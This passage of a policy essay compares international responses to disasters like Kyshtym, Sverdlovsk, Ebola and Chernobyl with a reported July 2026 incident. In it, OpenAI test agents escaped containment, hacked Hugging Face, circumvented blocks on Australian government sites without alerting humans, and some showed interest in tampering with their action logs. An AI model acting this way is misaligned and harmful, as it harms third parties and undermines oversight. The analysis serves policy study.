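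Simple comparisons can also mislead. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Natural Disasters and Political Violence* (2019) reports that 20 of the 30 countries with the most battle deaths between 1989 and 2018 also lost more than 1,000 people to disasters. Weak government could cause both, and a large population makes both more likely. Neighbours can also avoid war without helping one another. Hamner (2008) found that countries sharing a water source were less likely to fight during a drought, but in some tests they also cooperated less.

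### A rule for bystanders

A simple rule, again only illustrative, sets out a bystander's side of the decision. It helps when

p × s × H > c + g

H is the total harm the disaster would do without outside help, and s is the share of that harm the bystander expects to suffer. The bystander's help would avert a fraction p of the harm and cost c. The last term, g, is what the bystander would gain by not helping, such as a weaker rival or new customers for its exports.

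Suppose H is 100, p is 0.3, c is 2 and g is 5. A bystander that expects to bear a fifth of the harm (s = 0.2) would save 6 by helping but give up 7, so it stands aside. If it expects to bear two fifths (s = 0.4), it would save 12, so it helps. The threshold for helping is a share of about 23%. Without the advantage from standing aside, it would be about 7%, so in this example rivalry matters much more than the cost of the help.

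The rule also shows why even friendly states may need an agreement. Suppose ten states gain nothing from the disaster and each expects 5% of the harm. Helping would reduce a state's own expected harm by 1.5 but require it to give up 2, so none of them helps. Yet help from just one state would reduce the ten states' combined harm by 15.

Governments base their decisions on the share of the harm they expect to bear, which may be very different from the share they end up bearing. In January 2020, when the US commerce secretary expected China's outbreak to bring jobs home, the US share looked close to zero.

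The rule predicts no aid after a distant earthquake, but governments often send it. They may do so out of sympathy, or to gain influence or a good reputation. *Determinants of International Emergency Aid* (Fink and Redaelli, 2011) studied 270 natural disasters and found that need was a major reason for aid, but that donors also favoured small countries, nearby countries, oil exporters and their own former colonies.

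More surprisingly, donors favoured countries that were less politically aligned with them. We would expect the opposite if governments simply profited from the misfortunes of states not aligned with them. Perhaps aid earns more goodwill from a country that is not yet an ally. *The Speed of Aid* suggests that donors' commercial and geopolitical interests may also affect how quickly they respond. For some bystanders, then, g is negative, because they gain more by helping than by standing aside.

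### Kyshtym: a rival keeps the secret

On 29 September 1957 a tank of radioactive waste exploded at Mayak, a secret plant in the southern Urals that made plutonium for Soviet nuclear weapons. The accident is named after Kyshtym, a nearby town that appeared on published maps. The tank's cooling system had failed unnoticed, and the explosion threw off a 160-ton concrete lid. In *The Kyshtym Explosion*, the historian Kate Brown describes fallout over farmland where people in 87 villages were harvesting. The next day soldiers in protective suits told them to bury the crops, and children helped with their bare hands.

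Soviet authorities eventually moved more than 10,000 people. Nobody abroad is known to have been harmed, so the origin share was close to 100%.

The CIA had heard of a nuclear accident by May 1958, because Soviet staff and visitors at the Brussels world's fair were talking about one. According to NZPA's *C.I.A. accused of hiding news of Soviet N-disaster*, an American campaign group obtained 14 of the agency's documents in 1977, but the CIA withheld another 15, mainly on grounds of national security. Thomas Rabl, writing for the Environment & Society Portal in 2012, argues that the US government kept quiet to protect the young American nuclear industry and to avoid questions about Hanford, its plutonium site in Washington State.

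Since no harm was expected at home, the rule correctly predicts that Washington would not help. Washington also kept quiet about the disaster, although publicising it could have embarrassed a Cold War rival. If Rabl is right, it did so because it ran the same kind of plant, and bad news about Soviet nuclear waste would have raised doubts about its own. A state can therefore have a reason to keep a rival's disaster secret when it faces the same hazard.

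But the evidence for that motive is thin. Publishing the reports could have exposed the CIA's informants and spy flights. Rabl says the agency had a clear picture by 1960, but the documents the CIA released in 1977 dated the accident to the spring of 1958 and did not establish whether a nuclear plant or a waste store had exploded. The withheld documents may have been more precise.

Some American experts also seem to have been honestly mistaken. Zhores Medvedev, an exiled Soviet biologist, wrote in 1976 that buried nuclear waste had exploded in the Urals. In a Los Alamos laboratory report, *An Analysis of the Alleged Kyshtym Disaster* (1982), Soran and Stillman accepted that the area was contaminated but blamed years of careless pollution, including acid rain from the plant's chimney. Soviet records opened after 1991 show that Medvedev was much closer to the truth, according to *Soviet nuclear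 disasters* (2019).

The Department of Energy had requested the Los Alamos report, which acknowledged that Medvedev's story mattered for American decisions about nuclear waste. But in 1979 Oak Ridge, another government laboratory, had published a study that largely supported Medvedev, which would have been very unlikely if there had been a government-wide cover-up.

The rule leaves out the harm the silence did to people who lived near Hanford. Hanford also kept its most radioactive waste in underground tanks, and its neighbors had good reason to want to know that such a tank could explode. A disaster abroad can reveal a danger at home even when none of the harm crosses the border. Moscow did not admit the accident until June 1989. It said it had kept it secret because the plant was military, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Acknowledge 1957 Accident*.

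### Sverdlovsk: a rival makes an accusation

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed 68 people. Again no harm reached another country, and the first reports came out months later, when it was too late for foreign help. But this time the United States publicly accused the Soviet Union.

The two governments had joined a 1972 treaty that banned biological weapons, and in March 1980 its members were meeting in Geneva to review it. Time's *Infected meat or a weapon?* reports that the State Department said people in the city might have been accidentally exposed to a biological weapon from a nearby factory. Moscow admitted an anthrax outbreak but blamed infected animal carcasses. A department spokesman first called this explanation "plausible", but senior officials then said they were not satisfied. The Soviet news agency TASS replied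 that the Americans had invented the charge as an excuse to stockpile their own biological weapons.

American officials disagreed in private about what the leak proved. In the Office of the Historian's *Intelligence Assessment*, a secret paper from the same month, most agencies on an intelligence committee saw a high probability that the Soviets still had an active weapons programme at the site. The State Department thought the leak had involved weapons stocks but saw too little evidence of current production.

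Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the government, was more doubtful. The National Security Archive explains that most of the evidence came second-hand from Soviet doctors, and that an American professor living in Sverdlovsk at the time had noticed nothing unusual. Other scientists pointed out that the spores could have come from defensive research, which the treaty allowed.

The main American charge was right. In 1992 Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the outbreak. Meselson then led Russian and American researchers who interviewed survivors, studied public health records and traced the spores to the laboratory, as The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab* reported.

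The United States had more to gain from speaking out about Sverdlovsk than about Kyshtym. It had given up its own biological weapons in 1969, so it had no similar industry to protect. Relations were already very bad because the Soviet army had invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. The leak was also evidence that the Soviet Union had broken a treaty, and the treaty's other members had a right to know. The accusation was useful propaganda, but it was also a reasonable attempt to enforce a rule, and the United States would probably have needed to make it in some form even if relations had been good.

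It achieved little at first. The treaty had no inspectors who could settle the matter, and Moscow kept blaming tainted meat for more than a decade. In 1986 the members agreed to exchange information every year about unusual outbreaks and high-security laboratories, but many have often failed to send any. Talks on a system of inspections collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft.

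### Ebola: closed borders and foreign soldiers

The Ebola epidemic that began in Guinea at the end of 2013 spread across borders. It killed more than 11,300 people, about 2,500 of them in Guinea, 4,800 in Liberia and 4,000 in Sierra Leone. Guinea had less than a quarter of the deaths, but all except 15 were in these three neighbouring countries.

The states near the Ebola epidemic were most at risk, and several shut their borders. Ivory Coast closed its border with Guinea and Liberia in August 2014, and Senegal closed its border with Guinea. The largest aid efforts came from much farther away. On 16 September, two weeks before doctors diagnosed the first case in the United States, the American government announced that it would send up to 3,000 troops to Liberia to build treatment centres and move supplies. Britain sent soldiers to Sierra Leone, France concentrated on Guinea, and China and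 Cuba sent medical teams. On 18 September the UN Security Council unanimously called the epidemic a threat to international peace and security.

The neighbours faced the largest expected share of harm among the bystanders, but they were not the most generous. They had few doctors and little money to spare, so helping would have strained them more and achieved less. For the United States, s was small but H was potentially enormous. A week after the announcement, American health officials projected that Liberia and Sierra Leone could have up to 1.4 million cases by the following January if nothing changed. Bystanders also had little to gain from the three countries' suffering, because those countries were poor and were nobody's rivals.

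Historical ties determined who helped whom. Britain helped Sierra Leone and France helped Guinea, both former colonies, and the United States helped Liberia, where freed American slaves had settled. This fits Fink and Redaelli's finding about former colonies much better than it fits any calculation of risk.

The rule also leaves out a third option besides helping and standing aside. A state can try to reduce its own share of the harm, as some did by closing their borders. In the earlier example, a state that helps would instead stand aside if closing its border cut s from 0.4 to 0.2. Self-protection can therefore weaken the motive for stopping a disaster at its source, though it need not. Australia stopped issuing visas to people from the affected countries in October 2014, but in November it agreed to pay for a treatment centre in Sierra Leone.

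Much of the military help came too late. The charity Médecins Sans Frontières said in June that the epidemic was out of control, but WHO did not declare an emergency until August. New cases in Liberia were already falling when the American centres opened, and the 11 that the troops built treated only 28 Ebola patients. The value of p had fallen while governments were deciding what to do.

### Why do some disasters lead to treaties?

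None of these three disasters produced a new treaty. Five conditions seem to make one more likely:

- An institution with technical expertise, which governments trust to bring them together, already exists.
- The cause of the disaster is clear.
- The harm crosses borders.
- The main governments' political interests point the same way.
- Workable solutions are ready before the disaster happens.

The list develops an idea from the political scientist John Kingdon, who argued that major policy change comes when a recognised problem, a ready solution and favourable politics coincide. Such moments are brief, so governments have little time to develop a solution from scratch. In 1986 the IAEA already had guidelines to build on.

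Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) reach similar conclusions in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the British think tank Chatham House that draws on the 2008 financial crisis, the 2017 WannaCry cyberattack and COVID-19. They identify four factors: whether leaders present an event as a shared crisis, whether someone's authority to act is accepted, whether institutions can turn decisions into action, and whether the main actors' incentives align. They think crises that hurt all the major powers about equally offer the best prospects for comprehensive rules.

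The 2008 financial crisis is a good example of states making new rules after a disaster. Banks failed in the major economies at the same time, and central banks and finance ministries already had the powers and staff to respond. Governments turned an existing forum into the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system, and agreed on stricter rules for how much capital banks must hold. But rich countries wrote most of these rules, and poorer countries that had also suffered had little say.

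WannaCry, a program that locked computers and demanded payment, infected more than 200,000 machines in about 100 countries within a day. It disrupted more than a third of England's hospital trusts and cost the health service £92 million. Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks afterwards, but little changed internationally, which Wilkinson and colleagues blame on the lack of any institution with authority over the problem. They also say the attack helped clarify that hospitals are off limits to state hackers, though governments had drawn up the relevant UN norms two years earlier.

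Whether states agree on new rules after a disaster may depend more on what the rules require than on whether the disaster harmed them equally. By most measures, the damage from Chernobyl in 1986 fell heavily on the Soviet Union, yet states adopted two conventions later that year, which required little of governments. COVID-19 hurt every major economy, but the Pandemic Agreement is still incomplete. Its unfinished annex would commit manufacturers to reserve part of their output for WHO.

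### Three Mile Island and Fukushima

Three Mile Island and Fukushima involved the same industry and international agency as Chernobyl, so comparing Chernobyl with them is a better test than comparing it with a virus or a bank failure.

On 28 March 1979 a cooling fault and operators' mistakes caused a partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. It released very little radiation and killed nobody, although about 140,000 people left the area. The United States tightened its reactor regulations, and the industry set up an institute to inspect its plants. Other governments asked for information, and France and the Netherlands sent observers, but nobody negotiated a treaty.

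Three Mile Island fits the condition about cross-border harm. The IAEA existed and the cause was clear, but foreign governments saw an American problem that America could fix. The accident still contributed to later international safety efforts. In 1982 the IAEA began sending teams of experts to review plants that invited them, and the American institute became the model for the international operators' association founded after Chernobyl. But Three Mile Island was also far less severe than Chernobyl, so the comparison cannot show whether governments responded in 1986 because the harm crossed borders or because the accident was so severe.

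Fukushima is more informative because it was severe. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami cut off power to a nuclear plant on Japan's east coast, and three reactors melted down. More than 150,000 people left their homes. The wind carried most of the radioactive material out over the Pacific, so other countries received very little. In September the IAEA's members endorsed a nuclear safety action plan, but it was not binding.

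Switzerland then proposed an amendment to the main treaty on nuclear safety, which dates from 1994. It would have required governments to limit radioactive releases through improvements to old reactors as well as the design of new ones. An institution, a clear cause and a draft text already existed. But the United States and other countries with many reactors opposed the amendment, and in February 2015 the members settled for a nonbinding declaration with similar aims. Owners of old reactors would have faced large bills, while the danger to foreigners looked small.

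Nuclear law also had fewer gaps by then, since a treaty adopted after Chernobyl already required Japan to notify other states. A disaster may lead to no new treaty partly because an earlier disaster has already led to one.

Some of Japan's neighbours made use of the Fukushima accident long afterwards. When Japan began to release treated water from the plant into the sea in August 2023, China banned all Japanese seafood, although the IAEA had judged that the release would have a negligible effect on people and the environment. Relations between the two countries were poor at the time, and safety alone does not convincingly explain the ban.

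### How good is the evidence for the five conditions?

The table gives a rough judgement of five well-known cases. The ozone hole, which scientists reported in 1985, had no single state of origin. The table includes it because the treaty that followed, the Montreal Protocol of 1987, is one of the most successful in environmental law.

| Case | Institution | Clear cause | Harm abroad | Interests aligned | Solutions ready | Result |
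|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Few | No treaty |
| Ozone hole, 1985 | Yes | Not yet proved | Yes | Yes | Yes | Treaty in two years |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Two treaties in five months |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Yes | Yes | Very little | No | Yes | Non-binding plan and declaration |
| COVID-19, 2020 | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Partly | Partly | Treaty with an unfinished annex |

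All five cases had an institution, so having one cannot explain why their results differ. WannaCry suggests that lacking one matters, but it is only one case. A clear cause seems less important than the list implies. Negotiators signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had proved that industrial chemicals caused the ozone hole. The causes of Three Mile Island and Fukushima were clear, but neither accident led to a treaty.

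Aligned interests match the results best, followed closely by harm abroad. But alignment is the hardest condition to judge independently of the results, because the usual evidence that governments wanted the same thing is that they agreed. In 1985 few people would have predicted that Ronald Reagan's government, which generally disliked regulation, would support a strong ozone treaty. It did partly because the American chemical industry had come to expect profits from substitutes.

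Five conditions that can each be present or absent combine in 32 ways, so five cases cannot show which conditions are necessary. Wilkinson and colleagues had only three main cases, which they chose for their variety, and some of their lessons seem to conflict. They conclude from the financial crisis that a shock to all the major powers offers the best chance of broad rules, and from WannaCry that governments may coordinate faster after a narrow technical failure. Both could be true, but a single case is weak support for either.

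Focusing on famous cases also makes treaties look more common than they are. People remember Chernobyl partly because of what governments did next, and few lists of warning shots include Kyshtym or Sverdlovsk. Leaving out Ebola also skews the picture. WHO already existed, the cause was clear, the virus had spread to several countries and the Security Council was unanimous, but governments created only an emergency fund and a new programme within WHO. A fairer test would start with every disaster above a certain size and have researchers score the conditions in each before they knew whether a treaty had followed.

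## How did governments react to the AI break-in of July 2026?

Governments faced a small AI accident in July 2026. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well its AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) could exploit flaws in software. The agents got out of their sealed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. They were trying to solve the test, and nobody had told them to attack anyone.

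OpenAI had launched about 1,200 agents, and none of them alerted a human, according to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. This was probably a deviation, the mildest category on the scale that Stix and colleagues use for loss of control. Even so, on 23 September the chief executives of OpenAI, Hugging Face and Anthropic, a rival American developer, briefed the UN Security Council on the risks of AI, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

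### Where the harm fell

The United States was the state of origin, and most of the known damage from the July break-in stayed there because the main victim, Hugging Face, was also an American company. But Hugging Face has French founders, and developers worldwide keep their work on its site. Fortune reported on 25 September 2026 that OpenAI's agents had also leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users, who could have been in any country.

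Clearer harm abroad came to light after the break-in, when OpenAI reviewed its other tests and training runs and found that its agents had entered Australian government websites in June. The table draws on Smalley and Greig's *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (2026) and on Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's account at a *Press conference* (2026) in New York.

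| Organisation | Country | What OpenAI's agents did |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | United States | Broke into its systems |
| Department of Education | United States | Tried to break into its website and failed |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | United States | Copied public data without their trainers' authorisation |
| Services Australia (Medicare statistics portal) | Australia | Opened non-public files and wrote files to an internal server |
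| New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics | Australia | Gained access without permission |
| Victorian Department of Health | Australia | Gained access without permission |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Australia | Used the site in a way that OpenAI thought consistent with public access |

OpenAI has since told Australia about a sixth government site, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), which relies largely on reporting by the Guardian. Most of the organisations the agents are known to have reached were therefore Australian, although the worst damage was in the United States. The Australian cases were mild. Albanese said the Medicare portal held non-sensitive statistics, such as spending figures, and there was no evidence the agent had seen anyone's personal details.

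The Medicare case is still the more worrying in some ways. At Hugging Face the agents were taking a hacking test, and OpenAI had switched off some of their safeguards to see what they could do. In Australia, OpenAI's researchers had only asked a model to look into public spending on medicines. When the portal blocked its requests, the model found a way around the blocks. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls this the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

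The list of victims is also incomplete. OpenAI's technical report on the incident mentions other organisations whose exposed login details the agents used in the attack on Hugging Face. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its own agents had compromised the systems of at least three unnamed organisations. Nobody outside the companies can work out an origin share for such accidents without knowing which countries these organisations are in.

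### How quickly OpenAI disclosed the break-ins

On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into its infrastructure, but it did not know whose system it was. As with Chernobyl in 1986, when a Swedish power station raised the alarm, the first warning did not come from those responsible. OpenAI realised around 18 July that its models were responsible. It told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July.

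For five days, the public knew about an AI attack but not who was behind it. Anthropic had disclosed the previous November that hackers backed by the Chinese state had used its models, so a foreign attack was a natural guess. When Albanese described the Medicare case, a journalist asked whether a state was behind that one too. Unlike reactor fallout, an AI accident can look like a deliberate attack, which gives the state of origin an extra reason to admit responsibility quickly.

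Fuller accounts followed on 26 August, about six weeks after Hugging Face's notice, when METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, published an independent investigation and OpenAI released its technical report. Both reports also came out in Chinese. After Chernobyl, the Soviet delegation took four months to explain the accident to foreign experts, and it played down the reactor's faults. METR, by contrast, reported that at least a fifth of the agents had shown interest in tampering with the records of their actions.

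OpenAI was much slower to tell Australia. It learned of the suspected breaches in mid-August but did not notify Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, until 10 September. That was twelve weeks after the AI agent got in, and two weeks after OpenAI published its report on Hugging Face. The notice was an email to a public mailbox. Australian officials then took five days to pass it to the country's cyber security centre, and Albanese did not hear of it until the weekend of 19 September.

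The difference fits the earlier rule about when a state reports a disaster. Hugging Face had already gone public and was investigating, so OpenAI had little hope of staying hidden for long, whereas Australia learned of the Medicare case from OpenAI itself. OpenAI gives a more innocent explanation, that it needed time to investigate and wanted to present a full account. That may be true, but a short warning in August would not have prevented a fuller report in September, and OpenAI now accepts that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

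### Australia: a strong reaction to slight harm

Albanese made the breach public on 23 September, New York time. He called it "obviously unacceptable" and complained directly to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about the delay and the email. He set up a taskforce that sits under his own department and includes the national cybersecurity coordinator, the country's signals intelligence agency and its AI Safety Institute. The government also referred the incident to a parliamentary committee on AI and sought advice on whether anyone had committed an offence that the federal police should investigate.

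OpenAI apologised within a week. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), it promised to help develop ways for developers and governments to identify and disclose such behaviour, "whether malicious or unintentional". It also offered money for Australia's cyber defences and a local response task force. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, apologised again before the parliamentary committee on 6 October. Anthropic told the committee that it had reviewed its records and found no unauthorised contact with Australian government systems.

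The reaction was large for a breach of a health statistics website. Much of the anger was about the delay, which suggests that a prompt warning would have done OpenAI less harm than its silence did. But the Australian government was also ready to act. It had already set up the committee and was preparing a law on AI standards, and Albanese called the incident "a clear illustration" of why the law was needed.

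Australia would have had a weak case against the United States under international law, because a few files on a server hardly amount to the significant, physical harm that the International Law Commission's articles require. At his press conference, Albanese talked mostly about what the company had done, and the company had assets, customers and a reputation to protect in Australia. In that respect, its position was more like Roche's after Seveso than Union Carbide's after Bhopal.

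### The United States: Washington watches, California sues

The White House was monitoring the incident, Revell reported on 23 July in *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment* (2026). Debate in Washington that week was mostly about Kimi K3, a powerful new Chinese model. *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026), a comment for the British think tank Chatham House, notes that the administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese models. A ban would not have prevented the break-in, since an American company had run the models on American chips in an American data centre. The government's reviews of new models would not have helped either, because they were voluntary and took place before a model's release, whereas these agents escaped during private research.

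President Trump continued to put winning first, telling reporters in September, "Whoever wins with AI wins." The companies sounded more worried. That month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown, and Altman said that competitive pressure from other American companies should never justify recklessness. OpenAI also cut off live internet access in the research environments involved.

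On 29 September Trump and leading AI companies signed voluntary commitments called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). By then the administration had many reasons to act besides the break-in, including a public resignation at Anthropic over safety. Binding national rules would probably have to come from Congress.

California went further and sued OpenAI on 16 November, arguing that the attack was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). OpenAI is based in San Francisco, so the state was suing one of its own largest companies. After Bhopal, American authorities acted mainly to protect people living near chemical plants in the United States. California had a similar reason to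 act, because the people it says OpenAI endangered include its own residents.

### Britain, the European Union and France

In the week of OpenAI's admission, Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, published research showing that every model it tested would sometimes cheat to reach a goal, whichever country it came from. The timing seems to have been a coincidence, but the result made it harder to dismiss OpenAI's agents as a freak case. The Chatham House comment, which was a think tank's advice and not government policy, urged Britain to build on this expertise and not to copy an American ban on Chinese models, because a ban would hurt British start-ups that cannot afford the leading American ones.

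The European Union's AI Act already regulated powerful AI models, but it does not cover research and testing before a model goes on the market. An unreleased research model did much of the damage at Hugging Face, so a European regulator would have struggled to act on that part of the incident even if the victim had been in Paris. The second model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale, so its part might have been easier to act on.

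France sought a wider agreement. On 9 November it joined Canada, four other countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, in signing the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised to warn one another of serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines. Neither the United States nor China, where companies build most of the strongest models, signed.

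### China: three different messages

Several parts of the Chinese state reacted, and not all in the same way. On 29 August, *Science and Technology Daily*, the science ministry's newspaper, published a long report that drew heavily on the two investigations. ChinaTalk describes its tone as strong but technical. The newspaper asked how people could detect such behaviour in time and stop groups of agents from making it worse, but it proposed no policy and did not gloat about American failure.

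The newspaper also interviewed Huang Wenhong, a security researcher at an institute under China's industry ministry. Huang argued that defenders would need AI to fight AI, and should treat every agent as a potential insider threat and restrict its privileges. A co-founder of the Chinese security company Qihoo 360 drew a similar lesson from the agents' persistence, saying that an agent can keep going after ten thousand failures, while a human hacker may give up after several hundred. Both were warning Chinese organisations about their own systems, and their warnings would have applied whichever country the agents had come from.

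State-led channels on Weibo, a Chinese social network, were more patriotic, promoting hashtags about OpenAI losing control and Hugging Face turning to China for help. ChinaTalk warns against assuming that Beijing ordered this, since Chinese media know that nationalism attracts an audience. Even so, the message was convenient for a government that promotes Chinese models abroad as an open alternative to American ones.

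On 30 August Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary channel owned by the state broadcaster and treated by many observers as a guide to Beijing's views, published a third message, mainly attacking Anthropic as a tool of Washington's AI arms race. The channel accused the United States of labelling Chinese models as safety threats because they were cheaper and more open. It argued that if an American company defined the rules, its competitors would always be on the "unsafe" side, and called instead for "a scientific definition that both sides can accept".

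The channel had an obvious interest in making this complaint, but it has some merit, because Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and also helps shape what people mean by a safe model. The dispute is harder to follow because the Chinese word *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security". An American official who calls a Chinese model insecure may be thinking of espionage, while a researcher who calls it unsafe may mean that it could escape control. The two sides will find it hard to cooperate against a shared danger if they disagree about what it is.

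China expected little harm from this accident and could gain some customers from it. Under the simple rule for bystanders, it therefore had no reason to help and some reason to exploit the event. Chinese state media responded fairly mildly by the standards of Sverdlovsk, perhaps because Chinese companies were building agents of their own. ChinaTalk judges that Beijing knows such threats will eventually reach China but does not yet feel much urgency.

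### Did a Chinese model stop the attack?

The most popular version of the story is that a Chinese model rescued an American company from an American model. Two days after OpenAI's admission, Sherman (2026) wrote in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that Hugging Face had used GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to detect and respond to the breach. China's state news agency, Xinhua, said the model had "saved the day".

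Later accounts describe a smaller role for GLM-5.2. Hugging Face first tried to study the attack with leading American models, but their safeguards blocked the material because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers to go through the logs. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) describes using the model to investigate. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who read both August reports closely, found no evidence that open models had provided significant defence in real time, and ChinaTalk reached the same conclusion.

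Some evidence suggests that a Chinese model did help to stop the attack. Yacine Jernite, who leads machine learning at Hugging Face, told the American broadcaster CNBC that the company had used the model, GLM-5.2, to analyse the attack and had contained it "very quickly using this model". Analysis can help with containment, since defenders need to know what an intruder has touched, but that is different from using the model to fight off the agents as they attacked.

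The true version still matters for policy, because American safeguards hindered an American victim, and a model the victim could run without anyone's permission helped. Any capable open model would have worked, wherever it was made. The Qihoo 360 co-founder told a Chinese audience much the same thing, saying the main lesson was not that Chinese models had beaten American ones.

### Did the break-in move the talks between Washington and Beijing?

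The United States and China agreed to talk about AI after Trump and Xi Jinping met in May 2026, before the break-in. On 26 July, in Hendrix's *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance* (2026), Graham Webster, a China specialist at Stanford University, described a "quietly developing new channel on AI" between the two countries. Trump and Xi met again in September, with a third meeting planned for November.

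Chinese and US officials discussed AI during trade talks shortly before the September summit. China called the exchanges candid and constructive in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the meeting "very successful".

The summit opened in Washington on 24 September. Kelly and colleagues note that it produced no formal AI agreement. Both governments said afterwards, however, that they would hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. The American statement refers to "Super Intelligence",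 Trump's preferred term for all AI, and the Chinese one refers to "AI".

The best evidence that the break-in mattered is the channel for reporting "incidents", which one would expect governments to want after a summer in which AI agents had broken into an American company and an Australian agency. Albanese revealed the Medicare breach the day before Xi arrived at the White House. But Xi was already saying that AI must stay under human control before anyone knew of OpenAI's role. He said so at a conference in Shanghai on 17 July, four days before the company's admission, and repeated it in Washington. Stan reports in *‘Always under human control’* (2026) that China's account of the September talks stressed preventing the "misuse and abuse" of AI, which suggests concern about criminals and terrorists at least as much as runaway agents.

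Trump's position does not seem to have changed much either. He agreed to the alert system but said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to keep America's lead, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The break-in probably made an incident channel easier to justify, but there is no sign that it changed what either leader wanted. Kelman found something similar for earthquakes and storms, which can speed up diplomacy already under way but rarely start it.

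Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue would continue when the two leaders met in Shenzhen later that month. He expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. A week later, the public statements still did not cover who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

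Some experts had expected less. Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, told Hendrix in July that the two governments would not agree on anything about open models until a major incident forced them to. They have not agreed on open models, so Nguyen may yet be right. The break-in put little pressure on them to agree, because it caused no known deaths or physical damage, and no known harm in China.

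The break-in is a poor guide to what governments would do after a serious accident, because the developer and the main victim were in the same country, the victim caught the intruders itself, and the developer admitted responsibility within days. The Chinese government never had to decide whether an American AI system inside a Chinese bank or power grid had got there by accident.

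## Who would be told of a serious AI accident abroad?

If an American AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese power grid, no AI law would require its developer to warn China. The developer might have to report the accident to California or EU officials, who could keep the news to themselves. Once the US government learned of the accident, general international law would probably require it to warn China, but that duty is vague and no court has applied it to software.

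### The general duty to warn

Article 17 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles requires the state of origin, in an emergency, to notify any state likely to be affected "without delay and by the most expeditious means" and pass on all the relevant information it has. In routine exchanges about a risk, a state may withhold industrial secrets and information vital to its security. A government protecting a leading AI company would probably claim the same exception in an emergency.

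The UN General Assembly commended the International Law Commission's articles on preventing transboundary harm to governments in 2007, but they are not a binding treaty. Much of their legal authority comes from the customary rule applied in the Corfu Channel case, in which Albania had failed to warn ships about mines it knew were in its waters. A country harmed by a runaway AI agent could appeal to that rule, and the state of origin could reply that the articles cover only physical consequences. There is no notification treaty for AI accidents like the one adopted for nuclear accidents in 1986.

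The duty also binds governments and not companies, so any warning abroad depends partly on what developers must report at home.

### Who receives reports now

| Rules | Who receives the report | Deadline | Duty to notify foreign governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | None |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | New office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | None |
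| EU AI Act and its code of practice | European Commission's AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | None outside the EU |
| China's rules on cybersecurity incidents | Cyberspace Administration of China, for most operators | 4 hours for most operators | None |

California's law has narrow triggers. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, explain that a loss of control or the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it kills or injures someone. A catastrophe also counts, but only if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The only trigger that requires no actual harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

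If people are in imminent danger, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. An agent that closed a foreign port for a week without hurting anyone might go unreported. State officials may pass incident reports to the federal government, but the law does not list foreign governments among the permitted recipients.

The EU comes closest to requiring cross-border warnings. Its code of practice gives developers of the most powerful models two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Separate cybersecurity rules require notice to other member states when an incident at an essential service, such as a hospital or power company, affects two or more of them. Gomez and colleagues point out that such rules cover AI accidents only incidentally, and they do not extend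 to countries outside the EU.

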